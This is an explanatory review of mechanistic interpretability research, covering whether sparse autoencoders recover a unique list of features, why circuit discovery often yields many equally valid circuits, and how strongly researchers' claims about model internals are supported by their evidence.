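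Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical list of features, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. Their evidence against completeness is stronger than their evidence against atomicity. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the researchers chose its size and sparsity too. "Einstein" can be approximately described as a sum of simpler features, but the network might still use it as a unit. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist.

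### Noisy training, several optima or no list to find

The disagreement between dictionaries has three possible explanations, and each makes the uncertainty about features a different kind of uncertainty.

| Explanation | Is there a right list? | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training is noisy | Yes, and better training would find it | Dictionaries converge as training improves |
| The objective has several optima | Yes, but the objective does not single it out | Dictionaries with equally good scores differ, and other evidence favours one of them |
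| The network has no privileged list | No | Different dictionaries explain the network equally well after every possible experiment |

If training is noisy or the objective has several optima, there is a fact about which features the activation contains, and researchers don't know it. If the network has no single correct list of features, the case is like that of a borderline heap, because researchers know the activations but the word "feature" allows more than one answer.

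Noise from too little training can't explain all of the disagreement between autoencoders, because some of it remains after much longer training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. They called a feature unstable if a similar one appeared in at most 5% of the other autoencoders. As they increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%.

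Training can also fail when a correct list of features exists. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. None recovered the full list, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. All reached a similar kind of wrong solution, so neither accurate reconstruction nor agreement between runs proves that the features are correct. Plascencia suggests that trained autoencoders may not reach the minimum of their objective.

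The training objective can also fail to single out the true features. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that when an autoencoder has more features than the data does, many solutions can have the same minimal reconstruction error, and some of these contain none of the true features. Training can also get stuck, as in their example where the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One learned feature responds to both and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while the other never responds. Small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot reduce the error, even though a perfect solution exists.

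Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely reappeared individually but together occupied a similar region of activation space in every dictionary. To see how this could happen, they built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared with almost every seed, but those in the plane did so only about 25% of the time. The autoencoders had found the plane but divided it up differently. In real networks too, autoencoders that find different individual features may still find the same region.

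When the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, most stable features disappeared. This suggests that the stable features reflect something the model learned. Removing stable features also harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features because those were active less often.

Some concepts may not divide naturally into separate directions. The days of the week, for example, can form a circle in activation space. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an autoencoder can capture such a shape either with a few directions that span all of it or with many features that each cover a small piece. Any division of the circle into features would then be a matter of convention. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*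 (2026) notes that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated features, so this example is disputed.

The best evidence for a privileged list would come from how the rest of the network uses the activations. Suppose that in the two-neuron example, whether a later layer writes "square" depends only on the second neuron. Changing "square" in dictionary A would then change only the shape word, while changing "blue square" in dictionary B would affect both the colour and the shape. This would favour dictionary A. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that researchers routinely run such tests on circuits but not on individual features.

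An engineer could still predict all these results from dictionary B, using more complicated rules, because both dictionaries contain the same information. The results favor dictionary A only if a simpler explanation is more likely to describe what the network is really doing. Someone who considers simplicity only a convenience could accept all the evidence and still deny that the network has a privileged list of features.

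### Differences that make no difference

We can know exactly what a network computes and still be uncertain about its parts. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, ICML 2026) studies this uncertainty in networks with one hidden layer, where an output weight multiplies each neuron's activation.

Swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer with five different neurons therefore has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 equivalent arrangements.

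A network with more neurons than it needs has infinitely many. Suppose that one neuron has an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, so an input of 1 produces 2 × 3 = 6. A larger network can split this neuron in two. If it gives one copy a share c of the work, it multiplies that copy's weights by √c and the other copy's by √(1 − c). With c = 0.36, the weights are 1.2 and 1.8 for one copy and 1.6 and 2.4 for the other, and the output is

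1.2 × 1.8 + 1.6 × 2.4 = 2.16 + 3.84 = 6

Any other share between 0 and 1 gives the same output for every input, so no amount of training data can determine c. The sum of the squared weights also stays at 13, so the usual penalty on large weights is the same for every split.

Rügamer confirmed this with artificial data from a network with five hidden neurons. As the number of examples grew to 16,384, the predictions converged on the true function, but the variance of the weights across equivalent arrangements did not shrink. Anyone with a trained network's file can still read c from it. But the question of which of the two copies is the original neuron has no answer, because each contributes part of that neuron's output.

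Some disagreement between dictionaries is equally harmless, which is why Paulo and Belrose ignored the order of the features. But dictionaries A and B sort the same pictures under different concepts, not just different labels. The importance of a difference can also depend on what people do with the network next. In another of Rügamer's experiments, networks had to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The uncertainty about equivalent weights distorted estimates of which weights were important, and correcting for it helped the networks adapt.

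### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

Mathematicians have long known conditions under which a sum of features can be decomposed in only one way. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) apply one such result in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. If each activation combines at most k features, no two different combinations of this size give the same sum, and the data are varied enough, then the dictionary is unique apart from the order and scale of its features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result that also covers networks with more features than dimensions.

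Song and colleagues argue that the pessimism about autoencoders has gone too far. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M and found an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different seeds. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because an average includes partial matches that a cutoff would exclude. Song and colleagues also used half as many features and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common.

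Studies disagree about which autoencoders are most consistent across seeds. Song and colleagues found that TopK was, while Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, found that older autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues add that the older type rebuilt activations less accurately at a similar level of sparsity. Song and colleagues also found that too large a dictionary makes autoencoders less consistent. When they trained autoencoders with 160 features on data built from 80, the dictionaries matched the true features with a score of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77 across seeds, because several learned directions could fit the same true feature and different runs learned different ones.

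Without further assumptions, no such method can separate two features that always occur together (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Pairs of texts can help. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder on the differences between the activations for two texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts but share the shape and the object. The autoencoder has to represent each difference with as few changes as possible.

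In the two-neuron example, the activations for two pictures that differ only in whether they are blue differ by (0.3, 0). Describing that difference takes one change in dictionary A and two in dictionary B. The same is true for two pictures that differ only in whether the shape is square, where the difference is (0, 0.4). Enough pairs of this kind favor dictionary A over dictionary B.

Joshi and colleagues prove that the answer is unique, apart from order and scale, under several conditions. The network must represent concepts as directions and have at least as many dimensions as there are concepts that change. The changes must also be varied enough that no two concepts always change together. They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, using a score that equals 1 when the learned features match the concept labels perfectly. On a set of words with correlated concepts, the method scored 0.90 and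 the best ordinary autoencoder scored 0.58. The advantage was much smaller on some realistic datasets, such as one about refusing requests, where the scores were 0.62 and 0.61.

The unique answer depends on which pairs of texts researchers choose. If every pair that differed in sentiment also differed in topic, the method could not separate the two. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point more generally, using the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet because one is magnetised. Paired texts can similarly reveal a distinction that was already in the network. But getting the same list of features every time does not show that the network uses the features on it.

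### Whether other networks have the same features

There would be less reason to expect separately trained networks to share features if features were only a product of how researchers divide up activations. Longon and colleagues tested whether networks look more alike after autoencoders undo the superposition. They paired the neurons of two networks as well as possible and averaged the correlations between partners. This score can be low even if both networks have the same features. For example, a neuron that responds to one feature has a correlation of 1/√3, or 0.58, with a neuron that mixes that feature equally with two others.

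They first trained small networks on the same 64 features from different random starts, and the networks mixed the features in different ways. Comparing autoencoder features instead of neurons greatly increased the score for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because these had room for few shared features. The score also rose in the deep layers of two kinds of image classifier, but fell in a middle layer of one of them.

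Autoencoder features were also better than neurons at predicting brain activity in people looking at pictures, by 13.9% for one classifier and 3.5% for the other. The autoencoders were not trained on brain data, so fitting to the brain can't explain the improvement. Longon and colleagues caution that the autoencoders may have constructed new features instead of recovering the networks' own. The paired classifiers also had the same design and training images, which could have given them similar features that a different kind of network would lack.

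## Which circuit produces the answer

Researchers who agree on a network's features still have to find out how the network gets from its input to its answer. They usually look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers. A circuit consists of neurons or larger components and the connections between them, called edges. Papers often refer to "the circuit" for a task, which implies that each task has exactly one.

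Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the permitted kind would determine its value. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the permitted evidence and criteria would rule out every other explanation. If several circuits would meet the criteria no matter how much of that evidence was collected, it is unclear what it means to call one of them "probably the circuit".

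### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's criteria single out one explanation by training networks small enough that they could list the candidates. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, which makes 2 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 18 edges. One way to compute XOR is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). A full explanation gives such a formula and identifies the neurons that carry out each step.

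In a circuit-first search, researchers start with the neurons, deleting part of the network and checking whether the rest, the circuit, still works. The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers, and a perfect circuit has an error of 0. The researchers then interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate by counting activations above a chosen boundary as 1 and those below it as 0. An interpretation is consistent if calculating with these labels always gives the same result as running the network and then labelling the outcome.

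An algorithm-first search starts with a formula and looks for neurons that behave like its steps. Suppose the formula is (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), and researchers think a certain neuron computes A AND B. They run the network on the inputs 1 and 1 and record the neuron's activation. Then they run it on 0 and 1, where the answer should be 1, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. The same swap in the formula gives (0 OR 1) AND NOT 1, which is 0, so the network's answer should also change to 0. Intervention interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the formula and the network agree. A perfect mapping of steps to neurons scores 1.

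In the XOR network, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each. So neither set of criteria identified a unique formula or a unique location for it.

### What remains uncertain in a known network

This network has 18 edges, every number in it is known, and a computer can instantly calculate the effect of any intervention. The remaining uncertainty must therefore be about how to describe the network. A second XOR network of the same size, which Méloux and colleagues list in detail, shows how such uncertainty can arise.

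One circuit in that network has 24 consistent interpretations. Its first neuron computes NAND ("not both") in some of them and NOR ("neither") in others, depending on the boundary.

| Inputs | First neuron's activation | Label with a boundary at −0.003 (NAND) | Label with a boundary at 0.321 (NOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
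| 1 and 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The second neuron behaves the same way. XOR is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, so the circuit can be explained with either neuron as the NAND and the other as the NOR. The activations are exact, and the two interpretations differ only in where they divide "high" from "low".

Interventions can still favour one of the interpretations. If the first neuron computes NAND, its label is 1 for both (0, 0) and (0, 1), so swapping its activations between those inputs should not change the answer. If it computes NOR, the swap should change the answer. The algorithm-first search ran tests of this kind on the whole network with all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain length. Four formulas had perfect mappings, and in all of them the second neuron computes AND or its opposite, never OR. For the full network, this rules out the interpretation in which the first neuron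 computes NAND. Someone who had seen only the circuit-first results would not have known this, but could have learned it from more experiments.

Twelve perfect mappings remained, but some of them hardly conflict. Two of the formulas, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons and differ only in that the labels 0 and 1 are swapped. Other mappings differ in whether OR is in the first neuron or the third. Both neurons pass the test, so the network may compute OR twice. The two mappings contradict each other only if each is taken to mean that OR is computed nowhere else.

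The large totals therefore include explanations that would fail a stricter test, duplicates that differ only in their labels, and explanations that each describe part of a redundant network. Someone who believes that every network has one true explanation could say that the criteria are too weak to find it. But any question that remained open after every possible intervention would be about what counts as an explanation, as with the borderline heap.

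### More neurons and more tasks

The number of explanations rises steeply with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are too low because they include only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

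The numbers fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. This may be because a network with more to do has fewer spare neurons. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do far more, so we can't tell from the toy experiments which effect is stronger in them. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which have only ten neurons, contained 3,209 working circuits. Each of these, combined with all the earlier layers, is a working circuit for the whole network.

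Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard, collects similar results for many other methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because a standard analysis didn't correct for the number of tests, it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that such a correction would not be enough for neural networks, because the evidence often fits several explanations equally well.

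### The effect of one edge

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, so they estimate how important each edge is and keep the most important ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examine how reliable this procedure is.

One of their tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Let x be this prompt and x′ a corrupted version with different names. Let Y be a measure of how strongly the model prefers the right name, usually the difference between the logits of the two names. The causal effect of an edge e is

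S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

where M_e(x) is the signal that the edge carries when the model processes x. The first term is the model's preference when it reads the original prompt but this one edge carries the signal from the corrupted prompt. The second is its preference in an ordinary run. If the preference falls from 3.0 to 1.8, the effect is −1.2.

Researchers want to know which edges matter for the task in general, so they average over many pairs of prompts:

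μ_e = E[S(e, x, x′)]

If the effect on a second prompt is −0.4, the average over the two is −0.8. The standard deviation is 0.4, half the size of the average, so the coefficient of variation is 0.5.

Measuring every edge's effect exactly takes a lot of computing, because GPT-2 Small alone has 32,491 edges and each needs its own run for every prompt. Most studies therefore use an approximation called edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the signal by the slope of the output at the starting point. If the output is the square of a signal and the signal falls from 3 to 1, the output changes by 1 − 9 = −8. The slope at 3 is 6, so the approximation gives 6 × (−2) = −12. A refined version uses the average slope along the path from 3 to 1, which is 4, and gives the correct answer, 4 × (−2) = −8.

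Méloux, Portet and Peyrard calculated exact and approximate effects for GPT-2 Small on two tasks. The coefficient of variation across prompts (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was often about 0.5 for the exact effects and often above 1 for the approximate ones.

### Whether the effect is random

A component's effect is fixed once the prompt and the corruption are fixed. In the example above, the effect on the first prompt is −1.2 every time anyone repeats the experiment, apart from rounding. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out that such an effect can be calculated exactly, but they also conclude that a component's effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property", which is misleading for a single prompt and a single corruption.

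The effect becomes a random variable, in the mathematical sense, when somebody picks the prompt at random, just as the height of a randomly chosen train passenger is a random variable even though each passenger's height is fixed. The average μ_e is also fixed, provided that researchers specify which prompts and corruptions it covers. So the exact coefficient of 0.5 describes a frequency across inputs. The edge matters more for some prompts than for others, but the coefficient is not evidence of chance inside the model.

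An edge's average score can be reliable even when its score varies widely between prompts. With 100 independent prompts and a coefficient of variation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5 / √100, or 5% of the average. With a coefficient of 1, it is 10%. But a small error can still change the circuit, because the circuit includes only the highest-scoring edges. If one edge scores 0.51 and another 0.50, and there is room for only one, changing a few prompts can change which edge is included.

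### How much circuits overlap

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measure the similarity of two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72, the index is 72 / 128, or 0.56.

They repeated circuit discovery in three ways, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They first used bootstrap resampling, drawing 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with some prompts repeated and others left out. They also generated entirely new datasets and reworded the prompts. Resampling looks by far the most disruptive in their averages, but the average for rewording excludes a subject–verb agreement task whose prompts were too simple to reword. The last two columns below are recalculated from their detailed results for the five model–task combinations that all three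 tests share.

| What changed | Overlap, as reported | Circuit error, as reported | Overlap, shared cases only | Circuit error, shared cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Surprisingly, resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than using new prompts did. A typical resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, which could explain part of the difference. But the circuits in the resampling test were also much worse. For the task with Mary and John, Llama's circuits disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of inputs after resampling, compared with about a fifth on new datasets. The three overlaps therefore don't measure how one good circuit responds to three kinds of change.

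The overlap can almost disappear when researchers change the method's settings. On a task about choosing a later year, two circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama model had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. On the task with Mary and John, two circuits shared a single edge, but each failed to match the model's answer 69% of the time. Disagreement between circuits this inaccurate is weak evidence that the model has several good explanations.

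### Five sources of variation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates estimation errors from cases where no permitted explanation fits well, where several fit equally well, or where researchers measured something other than what they claim. When circuits differ, it helps to subdivide estimation errors and to treat real differences between inputs separately.

| Why circuits differ | What would remove the difference | What the uncertainty is about |
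|---|---|---|
| Sampling error: too few prompts | More prompts | A fact that researchers don't know |
| Approximation error: inexact effects | Exact calculation | A fact that researchers don't know |
| Variation across inputs: the model processes prompts differently | Nothing, though researchers can report each group separately | A frequency across inputs |
| Choice of question: different interventions or corruptions | Stating which one is meant | Nothing, once the question is clear |
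| Non-uniqueness: several circuits pass the same test | Other tests or criteria, but no further data of the same kind | Often the concept of "the circuit" |

Unstable results alone don't show which of these is responsible. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard say that the instability they found is consistent with non-uniqueness but doesn't prove it. Other studies provide better evidence for the last three.

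*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports that models can process different examples of the same task differently. One task lists objects in boxes, such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C", and asks what one box contains. Circuits are scored on a scale where 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

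The comparison covered 136 pairs of such variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. When only one circuit works on both variants, it may include the other's mechanism, so the 7 pairs are the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms.

Averaging can hide these differences. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, a single circuit found on the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found with addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than having no circuit. Nearly all the edges in the mixed circuit were also in one or both of the circuits found separately for each task. The mixed circuit therefore summarized the dataset well, but it combined two mechanisms that the model uses for different prompts.

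**Choice of question.** Whether a group of neurons matters can depend on what researchers replace its activations with. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting their activations to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals also made almost no difference. Both experiments are correct, but they test different things. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. The model needed that constant signal, but there was no evidence that it carried information about any particular city.

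**Non-uniqueness.** In another experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions. In one about *The Lion King*, the model has to get from the film to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba".

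Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preference, so it would be wrong to call either subset "the" group responsible. Such cases were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after looking at some of the results.

Whole circuits can also be interchangeable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five models copy sequences of words, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should write D. They varied only how common the words were, and found 75 circuits. Even circuits for equally common words overlapped by just 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model, and circuits for words of different frequency overlapped by at most 0.03 less.

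They then added the edges found for only one frequency to a core of edges found for all frequencies. These edges improved performance on other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on their own, so they weren't specialised. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In a separate test, the same procedure did detect the difference in small models that used different mechanisms for two rules.

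The circuits differed in some respects. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. They conclude that discovery algorithms find one of a class of interchangeable circuits rather than a unique circuit.

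These studies show why overlap is a poor measure of whether two mechanisms differ. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues tested, two circuits for equally common words typically had an overlap of 0.39. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the circuits that failed on each other's prompts had a median overlap of 0.45. The figures are only roughly comparable because the models and methods differed, but a low overlap does not imply a different mechanism. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative.

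### Whether there has to be one circuit

A simple network makes the replies to non-uniqueness easier to compare. Suppose it copies a single input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, P and Q, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. If we delete either neuron, the circuit through the other still gives the network's original output for both inputs. The two circuits are equally small, and no input can distinguish them.

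Pragmatists reply that an explanation only needs to be useful. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations with different basic quantities but the same predictions. The circuit with P is as useful as the one with Q for predicting the output, but usefulness depends on the purpose. If an engineer tries to stop the network from producing a 1 by deleting only P, the network will still produce a 1.

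Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. This can't decide between P and Q, which are equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point with an example in which a symmetry of the model swaps the two smallest explanations. Preferring simplicity can also give odd results when one explanation is simpler than the rest. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one.

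The most promising way to reduce the number of explanations is to require more of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange tests, in which an explanation would have to account for all of the network's states and justify anything it leaves out. An explanation that included only P would fail because Q also affects the output when P is missing, whereas the explanation that either neuron is enough would pass. But explanations that differ only in labelling would still pass, and nobody has shown that the stricter rules always leave only one explanation.

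*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an interpretability task by the questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed and how errors are measured. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the smallest average error, apart from differences that researchers agree to ignore. Identifiability therefore depends on both the task and the network. If researchers ask only whether a circuit works when everything outside it is removed, and the answer must be a single minimal circuit, P and Q tie. If they also ask what happens when they delete each neuron, and allow "either is enough" as an answer, the tie disappears.

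According to the paper, this is compatible with the realist view that a network carries out one particular algorithm. A realist who wants to find that algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

### Certified circuits

Another response is to keep only the parts of a circuit that reappear reliably. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete each example in a dataset with probability p, run a discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in clearly more than a share τ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if it is missing from more than that share. Otherwise they abstain and leave the component out.

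According to their theorem, these decisions stay the same, with 99.9% confidence, for any dataset that differs from the original by up to r additions, removals or replacements, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. For images they mostly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1.

If someone replaces one picture, the 60% of runs in which the method deletes that picture stay the same. The other 40% could change, so a component with 95% of the votes could lose at most 40 percentage points. It would keep at least 55%, which is still a majority. If someone replaces two pictures, 64% of the runs could change, and the majority would no longer be guaranteed.

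The formula guarantees only a majority vote, which is weaker than the theorem's claim. For example, an algorithm might include a certain neuron unless one particular picture is in the dataset. Without the picture, the neuron is included in every run, and the method certifies it as part of the circuit. If someone adds the picture, the neuron is included only in the 60% of runs that delete the picture. That is a majority but below the required 95%, so the method abstains. One edit can therefore change the decision, although it can't change a component from certified inside the circuit to certified outside it.

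The vote produced smaller circuits. On three language tasks, certified circuits for GPT-2 Small matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer edges. For an image classifier, certified circuits used 34% of the components instead of 70%, and accuracy rose from 83% to 95%. The certified circuit for digital watches left out neurons that responded to hands and wrists.

Anani and colleagues measured each image circuit's accuracy only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. This may partly explain why certified circuits scored 94% on a set of difficult pictures where the full network scored 7%.

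A stable circuit is also not necessarily unique. In the network with P and Q, an algorithm that always picks the first neuron in the list would choose P every time. The method would certify P as inside the circuit and Q as outside it, even though Q works just as well. An algorithm that broke the tie at random would choose each neuron in about half the runs. The method would then abstain on both, and the certified circuit would not work at all. A certificate describes how an algorithm responds to changes in its dataset, so it can expose sampling error but can't show that no other circuit would do the same job.

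### What a distribution over circuits would describe

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard suggest that researchers describe a distribution over possible circuits instead of looking for a single true one. They regard their resampled circuits as a first approximation of this distribution. But such a distribution could describe at least four different things.

The resampled circuits show how a method's output varies with the prompts it receives. If an edge appears in 90 of 100 resampled circuits, the 90% measures how reliably the method selects that edge. A method with a constant bias could select a useless edge every time.

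A distribution can also cover different methods. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard combined 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2 Small, which they had found with various approximations and settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and the most common one was in 91.5% of the circuits. Including more methods that tend to miss this edge would have lowered that figure without changing anything in GPT-2.

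If a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, a distribution could give the share of prompts that use each one. For example, 70% of the prompts in a dataset might use one circuit and 30% another. These percentages would be frequencies across inputs, because any given prompt would still use the same mechanism every time it was run.

Finally, the distribution could express how confident a researcher should be in each explanation. The Dead Salmons paper proposes Bayes' rule for this:

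π(e | T) ∝ P(T | e) × π(e)

Here π(e) is the researcher's confidence in explanation e before the experiments, P(T | e) is the probability of the results T if e is correct, and π(e | T) is the updated confidence. The symbol ∝ means the calculated values still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1 across all the explanations. The update works well when each explanation predicts different results and one of the explanations is correct.

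If two explanations predict the same results, P(T | e) is the same for both, and the ratio between their probabilities never changes. A researcher who starts with equal confidence in P and Q will still give each 0.5 after a million inputs, and a colleague who starts with 0.9 and 0.1 will also keep those numbers. The paper argues that a spread-out distribution is the right way to represent such a tie. But the particular numbers come from the researchers' starting assumptions and don't measure anything in the network.

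In this network, P and Q are both active whenever the input is 1. It is certain that P alone is enough to produce the answer and that the network doesn't need P. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to P being "the circuit" assumes that exactly one of the two neurons produces the answer, which anyone who looks at the network can see is wrong.

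## How to word claims about a network's internals

Researchers often write that a model "encodes" a concept, or that they have found "the circuit" for a task. They rarely give a probability, such as 0.5, that a particular candidate is "the circuit", but the reader still has to work out what the evidence supports and what remains uncertain.

### Three rungs of evidence

Such claims can be graded on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues apply it to a model that refuses harmful requests. Let h be the activations at some layer, and let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

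An association means that h helps to predict y:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

A probe that accurately predicts refusals from a layer's activations supports the sentence "refusal is decodable from this layer". It doesn't show that the layer produces the refusals, because an earlier layer might detect harmful requests and affect both this layer and the answer by separate routes.

In an intervention, researchers replace h with a value they have chosen, h̃, and compare the results with the model's ordinary behaviour:

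p(y | do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(y)

The "do" means that researchers set the value instead of observing it. If the model refused 20% of a set of prompts before they changed a layer and 90% after, they can write that changing this layer changes how often the model refuses those prompts. They would need more evidence to claim that they have found the refusal mechanism, or that the change would work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training).

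A counterfactual is about a single case, such as whether a model that complied with a particular jailbreak would have refused that same prompt if h had been h̃.

The simplest counterfactual claims about a network can be tested, because an engineer can rerun a prompt with the same seed and change only h. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues are too pessimistic about these claims when they consider counterfactuals largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder, for example whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. To answer that, researchers must first know which activations amount to recognising harm.

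### How often the wording goes further than the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues used the ladder to code 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Each claim received one rung for its method and another for its wording. "Predicts" counted as rung 1, "mediates" as rung 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as rung 3. The gap between them is

gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

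so a probing study (rung 1) that reports that a model "encodes" sentiment (rung 3) has a gap of 2.

One claim could not be scored. Of the other 185 claims, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so a lack of space doesn't explain them.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, produced the main set of codes with some human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then coded the same claims with fixed instructions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.66 for the methods. For the wording it was 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold for substantial agreement that the researchers had set in advance. All seven models assigned the same rung to the wording of only 34.4% of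 claims.

The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% with Mistral Large. Even with Opus 4.5, the share was only 41.9% under the fixed instructions. The 53.5% is therefore the share of a chosen set of claims in which one coder found a gap.

Some of the coding rules are also debatable. "The circuit" counted as rung 3 even if the paper said elsewhere that other circuits might exist. When the researchers reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from conventions like this, the share fell to 47.0%. The codebook also puts "encodes" on rung 3, but their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an association. A probing study that uses the word would pass the checklist and still have the largest possible gap under the codebook.

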